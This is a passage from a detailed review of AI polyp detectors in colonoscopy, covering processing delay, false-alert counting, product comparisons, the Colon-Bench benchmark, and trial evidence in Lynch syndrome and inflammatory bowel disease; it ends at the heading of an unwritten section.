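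*Colon-Bench* (2026) tested how well general-purpose AI models answer questions about colonoscopy videos. Three models' accuracy fell by 2.5% to 7.0% when they were limited to a single frame. The size of the effect may differ for detectors, which draw boxes on live video instead of answering questions.

The full-length test by Lee and colleagues is closer to what CADe does in practice. Their system used a median filter, so it raised an alert only if most of the recent frames contained a detection. Lengthening the filter's window from 13 to 29 frames cut the false-positive rate from 8.3% to 6.2% and lowered sensitivity from 89.3% to 88.3%. But with the longer window, the system needs at least 15 frames with a detection before it raises an alert. That takes half a second at 30 frames per second, and a polyp at the edge of the picture may be gone by then.

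## How fast and how selective must a detector be in a live examination?

An alert helps only if the endoscopist sees it while the polyp is still in view, or soon enough to go back and look. Approved products manage this for most polyps. Their on-screen boxes lag the camera by roughly a tenth of a second, according to published figures, and in tests on recorded video the products typically mark a polyp more than a second before endoscopists react to it. Published counts of their false alerts range from 0.35 to 156 per examination, largely because researchers count different things.

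### Frame rate, processing delay and time to first detection

Three easily confused figures describe a detector's speed. The frame rate is the number of frames it analyzes per second. The processing delay is the time from the camera capturing a frame to the alert appearing on the screen. The time to first detection depends mostly on how soon the network responds to a polyp after it comes into view. A detector that analyzes 100 frames a second will still be late if it doesn't respond to a flat polyp until the camera is close.

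A detector can keep up with live video even if its delay is longer than the time between frames. The early system that Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2018) built could process at least 25 frames per second, with a delay of 76.8 ms. That delay includes preparing each frame and displaying the result, according to HospiMedica's *New AI Algorithm Enhances Polyp Detection in Colonoscopy Procedures*. At 25 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 40 ms. If the software had finished each frame before starting the next, it could have handled only about 13 per second (1,000/76.8). It kept up by working on about two frames at once (76.8/40 ≈ 1.9).

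A system that can't keep pace has a worse problem, because unprocessed frames pile up. If the video runs at 30 frames per second and the detector handles 20, after a minute it has processed 1,200 of the 1,800 frames, and its latest box belongs to a picture from 20 seconds ago. To keep up, the software would have to drop frames. The most accurate detector in the 2022 video challenge ran at 9.1 frames per second, so it would have to drop about 70% of them.

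### Where the delay comes from

The detector has 33 ms to process each frame at 30 frames per second, 40 ms at 25, and 20 ms at 50. Meeting that time limit keeps the system from falling behind, but each frame still has to pass through several stages.

The camera and video processor form the picture and send it along a cable to the detector, pixel by pixel, so the last pixel arrives almost a full frame interval after the first. The software crops and resizes the picture and runs the network on it. If the system uses smoothing, it waits for more frames before showing a box. It then draws the box, and the monitor displays it at the next refresh. The table adds up the delays from these stages for a hypothetical system, using round numbers.

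| Stage | Time | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the picture | 15 ms | 15 ms |
| Transfer | 33 ms | 48 ms |
| Preparation and network | 30 ms | 78 ms |
| Smoothing (waiting for two more frames) | 67 ms | 145 ms |
| Drawing and display | 17 ms | 162 ms |

This system keeps up with the camera because it processes each frame in less than 33 ms and can accept new frames while earlier ones wait, but every box appears 162 ms late.

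Published delays for real systems are only roughly comparable because they cover different stages. Quan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical evaluation of a real-time artificial intelligence-based polyp detection system*, report 33 to 50 ms for EndoVigilant, the system they tested. They put the usual lag of CADe systems at 100 to 125 ms and attribute it to recapturing the video signal and to computation. Soons, Rath and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time colorectal polyp detection using a novel computer-aided detection system (CADe)*, report that Pentax's Discovery takes about 100 ms from first detecting a polyp to marking it. The FDA's 2021 decision summary for GI Genius, reproduced in Innolitics' *GI Genius*, gives an acceptance limit of 120 ms for drawing the box, but the FDA blacked out the measured value.

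A detector can display its boxes late without delaying the video. GI Genius passes the live video on with a delay of only 29 microseconds, according to FDA's May 2026 summary, and adds the box when it is ready. *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* describes the product as having "zero time delay", which is nearly true of the video but not of the box. If the camera pans across the width of the picture in two seconds, a polyp moves about 96 pixels on a high-definition screen in 100 ms, so a box that is 100 ms late trails the polyp by that distance.

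The alternative is to delay the picture until the box is ready. The box then lines up with the picture, but the endoscopist is steering by a delayed view. Quan and colleagues warn that even a small lag can be distracting during polyp removal or while advancing through a winding stretch of bowel, so they showed the boxes on a second monitor and left the main one unchanged. Discovery also uses a second monitor, and its picture runs 15 to 30 ms late.

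### Waiting for several frames to agree

Smoothing means combining the results from several frames before deciding whether to raise an alert. Discovery, for example, requires three positive frames in a row. If its network first marks a polyp in frame 10, the system can't show a box until frame 12, which is two frame intervals later than it could without the rule, or 67 ms at 30 frames per second. The 100 ms that Soons and colleagues give presumably counts all three frames. The rule also prevents alerts from reflections that trigger the network for only one frame.

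The rule also removes some true alerts. Suppose a polyp stays in view for ten frames and the network marks it in frames 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network has detected it in 60% of the frames, but never in three consecutive frames, so the endoscopist gets no alert.

Multiplying probabilities can overstate the benefit of smoothing because it assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. A ten-minute withdrawal at 30 frames per second produces 18,000 frames. With a false-positive rate of 2% and independent errors, the chance of three false positives in a row starting at any given frame would be 0.02<sup>3</sup>, or 8 in a million. Smoothing would then almost eliminate false alerts, leaving about 0.14 per examination.

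But a fold that looks like a polyp in one frame probably looks like one in the next. Suppose each false detection has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame. The same 360 false frames then form about 72 runs, averaging five frames each. Of these, 64% (0.8<sup>2</sup>) last at least three frames, so the rule removes about a third of the runs and leaves about 46 false alerts.

This correlation is strong in the FDA's data on GI Genius. In the 2021 test, the device made about 156 false marks per patient, counting repeated marks on the same spot as one. Of these, 65 lasted more than 100 ms, or three frames at 30 per second. If the errors were independent, hardly any would have lasted that long. The table shows what remains when shorter marks are ignored.

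| Marks counted | False marks per patient | Polyps marked by the time the average endoscopist saw them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 156.3 | 82.0% |
| Over 100 ms | 65.0 | 70.0% |
| Over 200 ms | 33.1 | 59.3% |
| Over 500 ms | 9.9 | 35.5% |
| Over 1 second | 3.9 | 20.8% |
| Over 2 seconds | 1.3 | 10.4% |

Ignoring marks lasting 200 ms or less would remove 79% of false marks, but it would also reduce the share of polyps marked early from 82% to 59%. Many of the polyps not marked early may get a longer mark later, but by then the average endoscopist has already seen them. This test can't show which cutoff would help patients most.

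### Running the network on only some frames

A system can also save computing time by skipping frames. EndoMind, a freely available detector from a German university hospital, analyzes every third frame. *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems* (2023) states that this reduces both false alerts and processing delay. An earlier version that analyzed every frame had more false alerts but detected polyps sooner. With skipping, a new polyp may be visible for up to two frames, or 67 ms, before the network receives an image of it. If the system also required three positive results in a row, those results would span 200 ms instead of 67 ms.

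*Lightweight Frame Compensation for Real-Time Polyp Segmentation under Frame Skipping* (Gao, October 2026) tests a way to recover the accuracy that can be lost by skipping frames. The networks outline polyps pixel by pixel, and Gao ran each one once for every three frames. Feeding it a plain average of the three blurred the picture and lowered accuracy, so Gao trained a small extra network to merge them instead.

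TransUNet, a large network, had a Dice score on eight Colon-Bench videos of 0.723 when it processed every frame, 0.660 with plain averaging and 0.719 with the extra network. For ResNet-UNet, the scores were 0.685, 0.567 and 0.638 respectively, so the extra network recovered only part of the loss. Gao didn't test the simplest option, running the network on one unaltered frame in three and leaving the outline in place until the next result.

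The method increased speed by a factor of 2.05 to 2.55. TransUNet, for example, went from 115 to 293 frames per second on a powerful graphics card. Since 115 is already almost four times what live video needs, the method would matter mainly on cheaper hardware or where one computer serves several rooms. It may not make alerts appear sooner. Gao measured frames per second, not delay, and the method needs the frame after the one it outlines, which adds 33 ms at 30 frames per second.

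### How approved products do without an endoscopist

The FDA requires makers of these products to test the detector on its own. For GI Genius, Cosmo used 150 recordings containing 338 polyps. The device marked 337 of them in at least one frame, but it marked only about half of the frames that showed a polyp.

As a test of whether the marks came early enough, five expert endoscopists watched clips of the same polyps, mixed with polyp-free clips, and stopped the video when they saw a polyp. After a correction for their reaction times, GI Genius marked the polyps 1.27 seconds earlier than the average endoscopist (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.68). This is encouraging, but the test recordings came from the same clinical trial as the training recordings, which probably helped the detector even though the patients were different.

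Later versions did better on the same 150 recordings. Sensitivity per lesion rose from 82.0% to 86.5% in version 2.0, according to Innolitics, and the FDA's 2026 summary gives 88.07%. False marks lasting under half a second fell from about 146 per patient in the first version to 97 in the current one, while longer ones stayed at about 10. The current version's false marks total 636 frames per recording, so each lasts about six frames on average, or roughly a fifth of a second.

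Other makers report higher sensitivities, but they define detection differently. Innolitics lists 97.87% for SKOUT and 98.27% for CADDIE. CADDIE's figure counts a polyp as detected if the device marked it for more than half a second. GI Genius scored only 35.5% for marks of that length in 2021, but its marks also had to appear before the average endoscopist saw the polyp. The CADDIE and GI Genius figures therefore don't show which product is better.

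Independent comparisons on the same videos are more useful. The 2023 German study tested two versions of GI Genius and two settings of Olympus's ENDO-AID on 101 recordings containing 93 polyps.

| System | Polyps marked at least once | Mean time to first detection | False-positive frames (share of all frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GI Genius, version 1 | 93 of 93 | 1.51 s | 2.75% |
| GI Genius, version 2 | 92 of 93 | 0.61 s | 3.80% |
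| ENDO-AID, type A | 93 of 93 | 0.66 s | 2.52% |
| ENDO-AID, type B | 92 of 93 | 1.32 s | 0.63% |

Switching ENDO-AID from type A to type B removed three quarters of the false-positive frames but doubled the mean time to first detection. Updating GI Genius made it faster but raised its false-positive rate, although the rate had fallen slightly in the maker's own test, from 2.02% to 1.96%. The direction of a change on one set of recordings evidently doesn't predict its direction on another.

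The one polyp that GI Genius version 2 never marked was a flat serrated lesion that stayed in view for 10.2 seconds. If the endoscopist had also missed it, the patient's next colonoscopy would have come seven years too late. The polyp that type B missed was in view for only 0.87 seconds, and the endoscopist had missed it too.

Papachrysos, Smedsrud and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software*, compared products from Medtronic, Olympus and Augere Medical with five endoscopists on short clips from a hospital in Oslo. Across six versions and settings, the products detected 84.9% to 98.7% of the polyps, against 65.3% to 81.9% for the endoscopists. The median delay from a polyp's first appearance was 0.48 seconds for the products and 2.20 seconds for the endoscopists, whose time included pressing a key. The settings with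 the highest sensitivity also had the most false alerts, up to 5.6% of normal frames. (Several of the authors worked at Augere, whose product had the fewest false alerts and the lowest sensitivity.)

Watching clips is an artificial task, because an endoscopist who suspects something can normally stop and move closer. Endoscopists do much better in live examinations. In *PolyDeep Advance 1*, Davila-Piñón, Pedrido and colleagues (2025) tested a Spanish system called PolyDeep during 197 colonoscopies. The endoscopists couldn't see its output, but a second observer could, and told them about any alert for a lesion they seemed to have missed. Of the 410 lesions found, the endoscopists detected 93.7% without help and PolyDeep detected 90.5%. For polyps that didn't protrude from the bowel wall, PolyDeep's sensitivity was 82.4%, against 94.5% for the endoscopists. PolyDeep still led them to 26 lesions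 they had overlooked, so a detector can be useful without being better than the endoscopist overall.

### What sets off false alerts, and how to count them

Folds, stool, bubbles, leftover fluid and shadows all set off false alerts, in proportions that vary between studies. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Detection of Colon Polyps*, a 2020 trial, stool caused 29 of 52 false alerts and folds caused 10. Another nine came from ulcers, a cyst and growths beneath the bowel lining, which are real abnormalities but not polyps. By contrast, Hassan and colleagues (2020) traced most of GI Genius's false alerts to the bowel wall itself, according to Papachrysos and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that only some studies count the brief alerts that folds often trigger as the camera passes.

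Instruments can also set off alerts, but many tests exclude footage of them. The German researchers excluded all footage of polyp removal, which made up 21% of their frames. Papachrysos and colleagues excluded clips that showed instruments, more than a trace of blood, or mostly blurred views. The false-positive rates in both studies may therefore be lower than they would be over a whole examination.

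There is no agreed definition of a false alert. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* (Hsieh, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a common definition counts every activation, however brief. Other definitions count only alerts that the endoscopist noticed or had to check.

| System and source | What counts as a false alert | Number per examination |
|---|---|---|
| GI Genius, 2021 (Innolitics) | Any false mark, however brief | 156 |
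| GI Genius, 2021 (Innolitics) | A false mark lasting over half a second | 9.9 |
| Discovery (Soons and colleagues) | An alert sound with no polyp, as estimated afterward by the endoscopist | 20 or fewer in 90% of examinations |
| PolyDeep (Davila-Piñón and colleagues) | An alert sustained over several frames that the endoscopist rejected | About 2 |
| GI Genius, Hassan and colleagues (*A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods*) | A false alert that needed a closer look | 1.6 |

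The three counts for GI Genius range from 1.6 to 156. The highest is a better measure of how often something flashes on the screen, while the lowest is a better measure of how often the endoscopist's work is interrupted. In the study by Hassan and colleagues, the alerts that needed a closer look added less than 10 seconds per examination. Frequent alerts may also distract endoscopists or lead them to ignore the boxes.

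The 2020 trial counted 0.35 false alerts per colonoscopy, compared with the FDA's 156. So large a difference is hard to attribute to the quality of the detector. Comparing products would require applying one definition of a false alert to the same recordings.

### Can delay explain weak clinical results?

For approved products, processing delay can explain very little of the gap between benchmark accuracy and clinical benefit. A lag of 120 ms is short compared with the 1.27 seconds by which GI Genius detected polyps earlier than the endoscopists in its own test. The lag could matter for a polyp that crosses the screen in a fraction of a second. But even for the polyp that was in view for 0.87 seconds, the box would have been on screen for about three quarters of a second if the network had detected it at once.

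Clinical trials support the same conclusion, because their results have differed even when they tested the same product. In London, Ahmad, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of a real-time computer-aided polyp detection system during screening colonoscopy*, found an adenoma detection rate of 71.4% with GI Genius and 65.0% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference (P = 0.09). An earlier Italian trial had found rates of 54.8% with it and 40.4% without it. Both trials used early versions of the product, so any delay in displaying the detection box should have affected them about equally. Ahmad and colleagues instead suggest that their result reflects their endoscopists' high baseline detection rate and frequent use of a device on the tip of the colonoscope that improves the view.

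Slow detection of difficult polyps is a more plausible cause. In the Oslo comparison, the products' median delay was 0.48 seconds, but in the slowest 5% of cases the delay was more than 5.6 seconds. In the German comparison, the products marked flat polyps in 42% to 61% of frames, depending on the product and its settings, and dome-shaped polyps in 65% to 81%. Endoscopists also tend to miss flat polyps, so alerts may come late, or not at all, where they would help most. Faster hardware wouldn't fix this, because the network has to detect a polyp before it can raise an alert.

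Delay is a bigger obstacle for research models than for commercial systems. Some research models can't keep pace with live video, and even the detectors that Doerrich and colleagues trained on the whole procedures in REAL-Colon took 1.4 to 2.4 seconds on average to mark a polyp, not counting processing delay. The two groups overlap, though, since the first version of GI Genius, a commercial system, averaged 1.5 seconds on the German recordings.

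## Which abnormalities do the detectors cover?

CADe products are designed to mark polyps. They are not designed to mark the other abnormalities an endoscopist looks for, such as inflammation, ulcers, bleeding, abnormal blood vessels, and the flat precancerous change that can develop in chronically inflamed bowel. Their coverage of polyps is also uneven. Pooled trials suggest that endoscopists find somewhat more SSLs with CADe, but the estimates are uncertain. Trials in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer, have shown no clear gain, and there is little good evidence in people with inflammatory bowel disease.

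### What endoscopists look for and what the products mark

The abnormalities that matter most depend on why the patient came. In a healthy person having a screening colonoscopy, the endoscopist mainly looks for polyps and early cancer. In someone with bleeding or diarrhea, the cause may be an ulcer, an inflamed lining or a fragile blood vessel. In someone who has had ulcerative colitis for years, the endoscopist also looks for dysplasia, a precancerous change in the cells of the lining.

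| Finding | Do CADe products aim to mark it? |
|---|---|
| Adenomas and SSLs | Yes |
| Harmless polyps | Not deliberately, but they can look much like the others |
| Cancer | Only insofar as it resembles a polyp |
| Inflammation, ulcers, bleeding, abnormal vessels | No |
| Dysplasia in inflamed bowel | No, although researchers have built detectors for it |

Cosmo tested GI Genius on recordings of polyps, although the device's US indication uses the broader-sounding term "colonic mucosal lesions". In *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) also treat all eight systems they reviewed as aids for detecting polyps or predicting their type. A detector may still put a box on an ulcer, but the researchers in the 2020 trial counted such boxes as false alerts. The absence of a box is not evidence for or against inflammation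 or bleeding.

### Why the range is so narrow

A detector learns to mark what people have marked in its training data, which in most public collections means polyps. *Colon-Bench*, published in March 2026, compares itself with five earlier datasets. In four of them, polyps are the only lesions labeled, and the fifth labels parts of the bowel. Missing labels can also train a detector to ignore other abnormalities. In REAL-Colon, for example, a frame that shows an ulcer but no polyp counts as a negative frame.

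Labeled images of other findings are scarce. In the doctoral thesis *Abnormalities and Disease Detection in Gastro-Intestinal Tract Images*, Khan (2024) puts the number in the available datasets only in the thousands. Some conditions also look nearly the same, while a single condition can look very different from patient to patient. On HyperKvasir, a public image collection, one of Khan's networks had an accuracy of 0.92 but an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of only 0.60.

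A network can have high accuracy even if it misses every rare abnormality. If 20 of 1,000 images show abnormal vessels, a network that never reports them is right about vessels in 98% of the images but misses all 20 cases. A different design in the same thesis raised the F1 score on HyperKvasir to 0.91, which suggests the problem can be reduced, but that result doesn't come from live examinations.

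Some abnormalities also have no clear edge. A round polyp is easy to draw a box around, but inflammation may fade into healthy lining or fill the whole picture. Suppose one annotator draws a 100-by-100-pixel box around an inflamed patch, and another includes the faint rim and draws a 150-by-150-pixel box with the same center. Their IoU is 10,000/22,500, or 0.44. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, either box would count as wrong if the other were the reference.

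### How extra detectors add up

A company could add a separate detector for each rare finding, but each would produce its own false alerts. The TIMELY trial, which tested GI Genius in people with Lynch syndrome, gives a realistic rate. Ortiz, Daca-Alvarez and colleagues report 192 false alerts in 204 procedures, or about 0.94 per procedure, in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence system for adenoma detection in Lynch Syndrome*. They counted only boxes that stayed for at least two seconds on a clearly visible area where the endoscopist was confident there was no polyp.

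Suppose a company adds detectors for five rare findings, each present in 1% of patients. Each detector marks 90% of cases and raises as many false alerts as GI Genius did in TIMELY. The polyp detector also marks 90% of its targets. Endoscopists in TIMELY removed 575 lesions from 430 patients, so the example uses about 1.34 targets per patient. The table gives the results for 1,000 colonoscopies.

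| Detector | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 1,200 | 940 | 56% |
| One rare finding | 9 | 940 | 1% |
| Five rare findings | 45 | 4,700 | 1% |
| All six together | 1,245 | 5,640 | 18% |

The five extra detectors multiply the false alerts by six and add 45 correct ones. Many of those 45 would bring no benefit, because the endoscopist would have noticed the abnormality anyway. If endoscopists notice four out of five such findings unaided, the extra detectors reveal only nine more per 1,000 colonoscopies, with more than 500 additional false alerts for each of the nine.

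A single network trained on all six kinds of finding might do better, since a fold that sets off several detectors would then trigger only one box. The company could also raise the detectors' thresholds to keep the total at 940 false alerts. Each of the six could then produce only about 157, a sixth as many as before, and would probably miss more real findings.

### Fourteen kinds of lesion in Colon-Bench

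*Colon-Bench*, from a Saudi university, aims to fill the gap in labels without asking doctors to annotate every frame. It starts with REAL-Colon's 60 recordings and uses Google's Gemini models for most of the labeling.

1. A small, cheap model proposed 1,325 stretches of video that might show a lesion.
2. A more capable model reviewed these and rejected 422.
3. Another model drew boxes around the lesions, and tracking software carried the boxes from frame to frame.
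4. A further AI check, this time with the boxes visible, removed another 306 stretches.
5. A physician reviewed the remaining 597 and rejected 69.

The final 528 stretches contain 464,035 frames and about 300,000 boxes, and each stretch has a written description. The researchers sorted the stretches into 14 categories by searching the descriptions for keywords, and one stretch can belong to several categories. Sessile polyps (those without a stalk) appear in 411 stretches, bleeding in 252, ulcers in 160 and reddened lining in 112. The bleeding and ulcer counts look high for 60 patients without inflammatory bowel disease. Some of these findings may be wounds from polyp removal, and a keyword search can also count a stretch whose description rules the finding out.

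The physician checked only the stretches the AI had proposed, so this step couldn't recover lesions the first model had missed. Judging by REAL-Colon's own polyp labels, the first proposals covered 67.5% of the frames that show a polyp, and the final annotations cover 48.6%. Most of the drop came when the researchers limited each stretch to the frames with a box. They couldn't check coverage of ulcers or abnormal vessels this way, because REAL-Colon doesn't label them.

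The researchers then tested leading general-purpose models from early 2026 on short clips. One task was to detect whether a clip showed a lesion, which 272 of the 790 clips did. Another was to draw a box around the lesion. The models also answered multiple-choice questions about the unmarked video.

| Model | Clips classified correctly | Lesion clips recognized | AP at IoU 0.5 | Questions answered correctly |
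|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 85.1% | 90.8% | 0.181 | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.6% | 78.7% | 0.179 | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.1% | 93.0% | 0.237 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0% | 97.1% | 0.326 | 76.0% |

The models were fairly good at recognizing that a clip showed a lesion but much worse at locating it. The classification scores look better than they are, because a model that always answers "no lesion" would be right 65.6% of the time. Three of the Qwen models scored exactly 65.6% and recognized no lesions. Random guessing would answer 20% of the questions correctly, but Gemini 3 Flash answered 37.1% correctly without seeing the video.

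Gemini models also had an advantage because they had drafted the boxes, descriptions and questions. A Gemini model may match the answer key partly because it makes the same mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash, which had drawn the boxes, scored highest on that task.

The researchers raised some models' accuracy by up to 9.7% with a written guide to common errors. But they compiled the guide from benchmark questions that most models had answered wrongly and tested it on questions from the same benchmark, so some of the gain may come from data leakage.

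The published scores pool all the categories, and polyps dominate the collection, so the scores don't show how well any model recognizes, for example, abnormal vessels. All the tests used recorded clips.

The main evidence from live examinations concerns polyp detectors. Downes and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of CADe, and *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) pooled 48 randomized trials. Both reviews cover software that marks polyps, and neither reports a prospective test of a system that also covers bleeding, ulcers and abnormal vessels. Such a study may still exist, because neither review was designed to find one.

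### Sessile serrated lesions

SSLs are polyps, so CADe products should mark them. But SSLs are flat and pale, and according to Shinozaki and colleagues, they often sit in the ascending colon, where many deep folds can hide them. A detector can also miss visible SSLs, as GI Genius version 2 did in the German comparison. Missing SSLs matters because researchers attribute about 15% to 20% of colorectal cancers to the serrated pathway, in which cancer develops from serrated polyps.

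Early trials did not show that CADe helps find SSLs. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Colonoscopy* lists a 2021 analysis with an odds ratio of 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.23). The two reviews from 2026 are more favorable. Shinozaki and colleagues estimated risk ratios of 1.36 for ENDO-AID (95% credible interval 1.03 to 1.79) and 1.25 for GI Genius (1.08 to 1.46), but found no significant improvement with CAD EYE. Downes and colleagues reported risk ratios between 1.20 and 1.56, depending on the product, and none was statistically significant. They instead calculated odds ratios, of 1.01 and 2.76, for two products with very few SSLs in their trials.

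A risk ratio of 1.25 means that endoscopists found at least one SSL in 25% more patients. If they normally find one in 5% of patients, that would be about 12 more patients per 1,000 colonoscopies, and the credible interval for GI Genius would be 4 to 23 more.

The two reviews estimate broadly similar effects and differ mainly in precision. Downes and colleagues analyzed each product separately and left out most trials with a high risk of bias. Results varied considerably between trials of the same product, which widened their confidence intervals. Shinozaki and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all 12 products with data on SSLs, which can give narrower intervals when each product has only a few trials. With so many products, though, one or two may look effective by chance, and the lower confidence limit for ENDO-AID is barely above 1. A modest increase in SSL detection seems likely,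 but the evidence doesn't establish it for any one product.

Endoscopists can find more SSLs with CADe even when ADR doesn't change, because ADR doesn't count SSLs. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a 2024 trial of Discovery, ADR was 38.4% with CADe and 37.7% without it, but endoscopists found 0.30 SSLs per colonoscopy with CADe and 0.19 without it (P = 0.049). SSLs per colonoscopy was a secondary measure, and the difference only just reached significance. A few patients with many SSLs could account for much of it.

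Finding more serrated polyps overall may also have little clinical benefit. Endoscopists in TIMELY found more than twice as many serrated lesions of 5 to 9 mm with GI Genius (0.14 per patient, compared with 0.06 without it), but most were hyperplastic polyps, which carry very little risk of cancer in people with Lynch syndrome.

### Lynch syndrome

People with Lynch syndrome inherit a fault in a DNA repair gene. Their adenomas are often small and flat, and can become cancer faster than other people's. Detecting one more adenoma should therefore matter more to them than to most patients, which makes them an obvious group to test CADe on. *Colorectal cancer surveillance in Lynch syndrome*, a review from October 2026, warns that even small lapses in an examination can have disproportionate consequences.

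In a small German pilot trial published in 2023, endoscopists found adenomas in 18 of 50 patients (36%) with CAD EYE and 12 of 46 (26%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the larger TIMELY trial, which followed in 2024, Ortiz and colleagues randomized 430 patients at 17 European centers and found 0.64 adenomas per colonoscopy both with and without GI Genius. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 33% of patients with it (70 of 214) and 37% without it (79 of 216). Those using GI Genius also removed three times as many lesions that turned out to be clinically insignificant (0.21 per patient, compared with 0.07).

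The largest of the three trials is CADLY2, published in July 2026. Hüneburg, van Bokhorst and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-assisted detection and optical differentiation of colorectal lesions in Lynch syndrome*, randomized 757 patients at nine specialized centers in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain, and analyzed 733. ADR was 33.8% with CAD EYE and 30.9% without it (odds ratio 1.14, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.57). From a starting point of 30.9%, that interval allows for anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 10. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit. (Fujifilm supplied the system but had no role in the design or analysis.)

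Across the three trials combined, the ADR was 33.6% with CADe (211 of 628 patients) and 32.5% without it (205 of 631). This calculation is rough because the trials tested two different products, but it suggests any average gain is small.

One explanation is that the endoscopists left little for the software to find. Those in CADLY2 spent about 15 minutes on withdrawal and had experience with Lynch syndrome, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*. TIMELY offers weak support for this. Endoscopists with a low ADR found 0.71 adenomas per patient with GI Genius and 0.45 without it, while those with a high ADR found 0.70 with it and 0.75 without it. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

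Another explanation is that the products were trained on the wrong kind of polyp. Hüneburg told AGA that systems trained on the flat, subtle lesions typical of Lynch syndrome might do better. However, in consultation comments collected in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) software to help detect and characterise colorectal polyps*, Britain's Joint Advisory Group for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (JAG) describes polyps in Lynch syndrome as similar or identical to ordinary ones, apart from their faster growth. If JAG is right, special training would achieve little. CADLY2 can't settle the question, although it found no significant difference for flat adenomas, SSLs or advanced adenomas.

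### Inflammatory bowel disease

JAG argues that doctors should not use standard CADe to look for dysplasia in patients with inflammatory bowel disease (IBD), which includes ulcerative colitis and Crohn's disease, because both the dysplasia and the lining around it look different in these patients. Long-standing IBD carries a substantial risk of colorectal cancer. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* puts the incidence at about 1% ten years after diagnosis, 4% after 20 years and 14% after 30.

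Dysplasia in IBD is often flat and blends into the surrounding tissue. The bowel may also contain scars, active inflammation and harmless lumps left by earlier inflammation. A detector trained on polyps in healthy bowel could therefore overlook the dysplasia and mark the lumps instead.

Training detectors on the lesions they are meant to find seems to help, at least on still images. In 2023, Vinsard and colleagues retrained a polyp detector for dysplasia in IBD, where its sensitivity had been only 50%, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Advancing Inflammatory Bowel Disease Management*. *New Technologies for IBD Endoscopy* reports sensitivity above 95% for an IBD-trained detector on white-light images, though it did less well on images of bowel sprayed with dye, a common way to make dysplasia stand out. Another specially built detector, from Abdelrahim and colleagues, found 90.4% of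 lesions in a small real-time test.

The most detailed evidence for a standard product comes from *Complementary Roles of Artificial Intelligence and Disease-Specific Optical Diagnosis During Ulcerative Colitis* (Cassinotti, Zadro and colleagues, 2026). The study examined 82 patients three times in a row, first under white light, then under light that strengthens color contrast, and finally under the same contrast light with CAD EYE switched on. Together, the examinations found 281 lesions, of which 22 were neoplastic (precancerous, in this study). The white-light examination missed 16 of the 281, the contrast-light examination missed 7, and the examination with CAD EYE missed none. Of the 22 neoplastic lesions, they missed 4, 1 and 0 respectively, but this difference was not significant.

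The design strongly favored CAD EYE. By the third examination, the endoscopists already knew where most of the lesions were, and no fourth examination followed to reveal lesions missed in all three. Cassinotti and colleagues point out that the software raised its alerts automatically, but the person steering the camera knew about the earlier lesions. They acknowledge that the study can't isolate CAD EYE's contribution.

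After finding the lesions, the endoscopist also had to tell the neoplastic ones from the others, which were mostly inflammatory and about 12 times as numerous. CAD EYE's CADx function wrongly classed 68 of the 259 non-neoplastic lesions as neoplastic, a specificity of 74%, and missed 5 of the 22 neoplastic ones. According to Cassinotti and colleagues, *A pilot evaluation of the artificial intelligence system CAD-EYE* (Picardo, Menon and colleagues, 2025) had reported a specificity of 97.6% on still images of 97 IBD lesions. Part of the difference may come from the mix of lesions and from how each study classed inflammatory lumps.

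Retrospective comparisons show no gain either. *New Technologies for IBD Endoscopy* cites ADRs of 5.2% and 3.8% in a study of CADe in IBD surveillance, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.315). Downes and colleagues calculate a risk ratio of 0.62 for a retrospective study of GI Genius, meaning endoscopists found adenomas in fewer patients when they used it. Retrospective studies can't ensure the two groups were alike, so this is weak evidence that the device did harm.

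### Why most trials left these patients out

Downes and colleagues found that trials commonly excluded people at higher risk, including those with IBD. Alali, Alhashmi and colleagues (2025) excluded people with IBD or familial polyposis from their trial in Kuwait, *Artificial Intelligence for Adenoma and Polyp Detection During Screening and Surveillance Colonoscopy*. TIMELY also excluded people with IBD, even though it studied a high-risk group. NICE's reviewers noted that most studies had excluded people with Lynch syndrome and that the products' training data came from general populations. NICE cited this lack of evidence when it advised against routinely using them in people with Lynch syndrome outside research.

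Trials exclude these groups for practical reasons. People with Lynch syndrome are few and are often examined at specialized centers, so a general trial might enroll only a handful. Including them would make the results harder to interpret without providing enough data to analyze them separately. In IBD, the usual measure of success, ADR, is also a poor fit because it counts ordinary adenomas, while the main concern is flat dysplasia.

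The low ADR in IBD also makes it harder to run a large enough trial. A trial needs about 385 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in ADR from 40% to 50%. Detecting the same relative improvement in IBD, from 4% to 5%, would take about 6,700 per group. The nine centers in CADLY2 took almost two and a half years to recruit 757 patients in total.

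## How do alerts change what the endoscopist does?

Most correct alerts change nothing, because the endoscopist has already seen the polyp. An alert for an overlooked polyp helps only if the endoscopist believes it. Alerts may also change how endoscopists search. In an experiment with recorded video, people's eyes moved less when the software was on. In a Polish study, after the software was introduced, experienced endoscopists working without it found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before. Studies from Japan and Norway found no such decline, so it is unclear whether regular use makes endoscopists worse at finding polyps without the software.

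### From an alert to a removed adenoma

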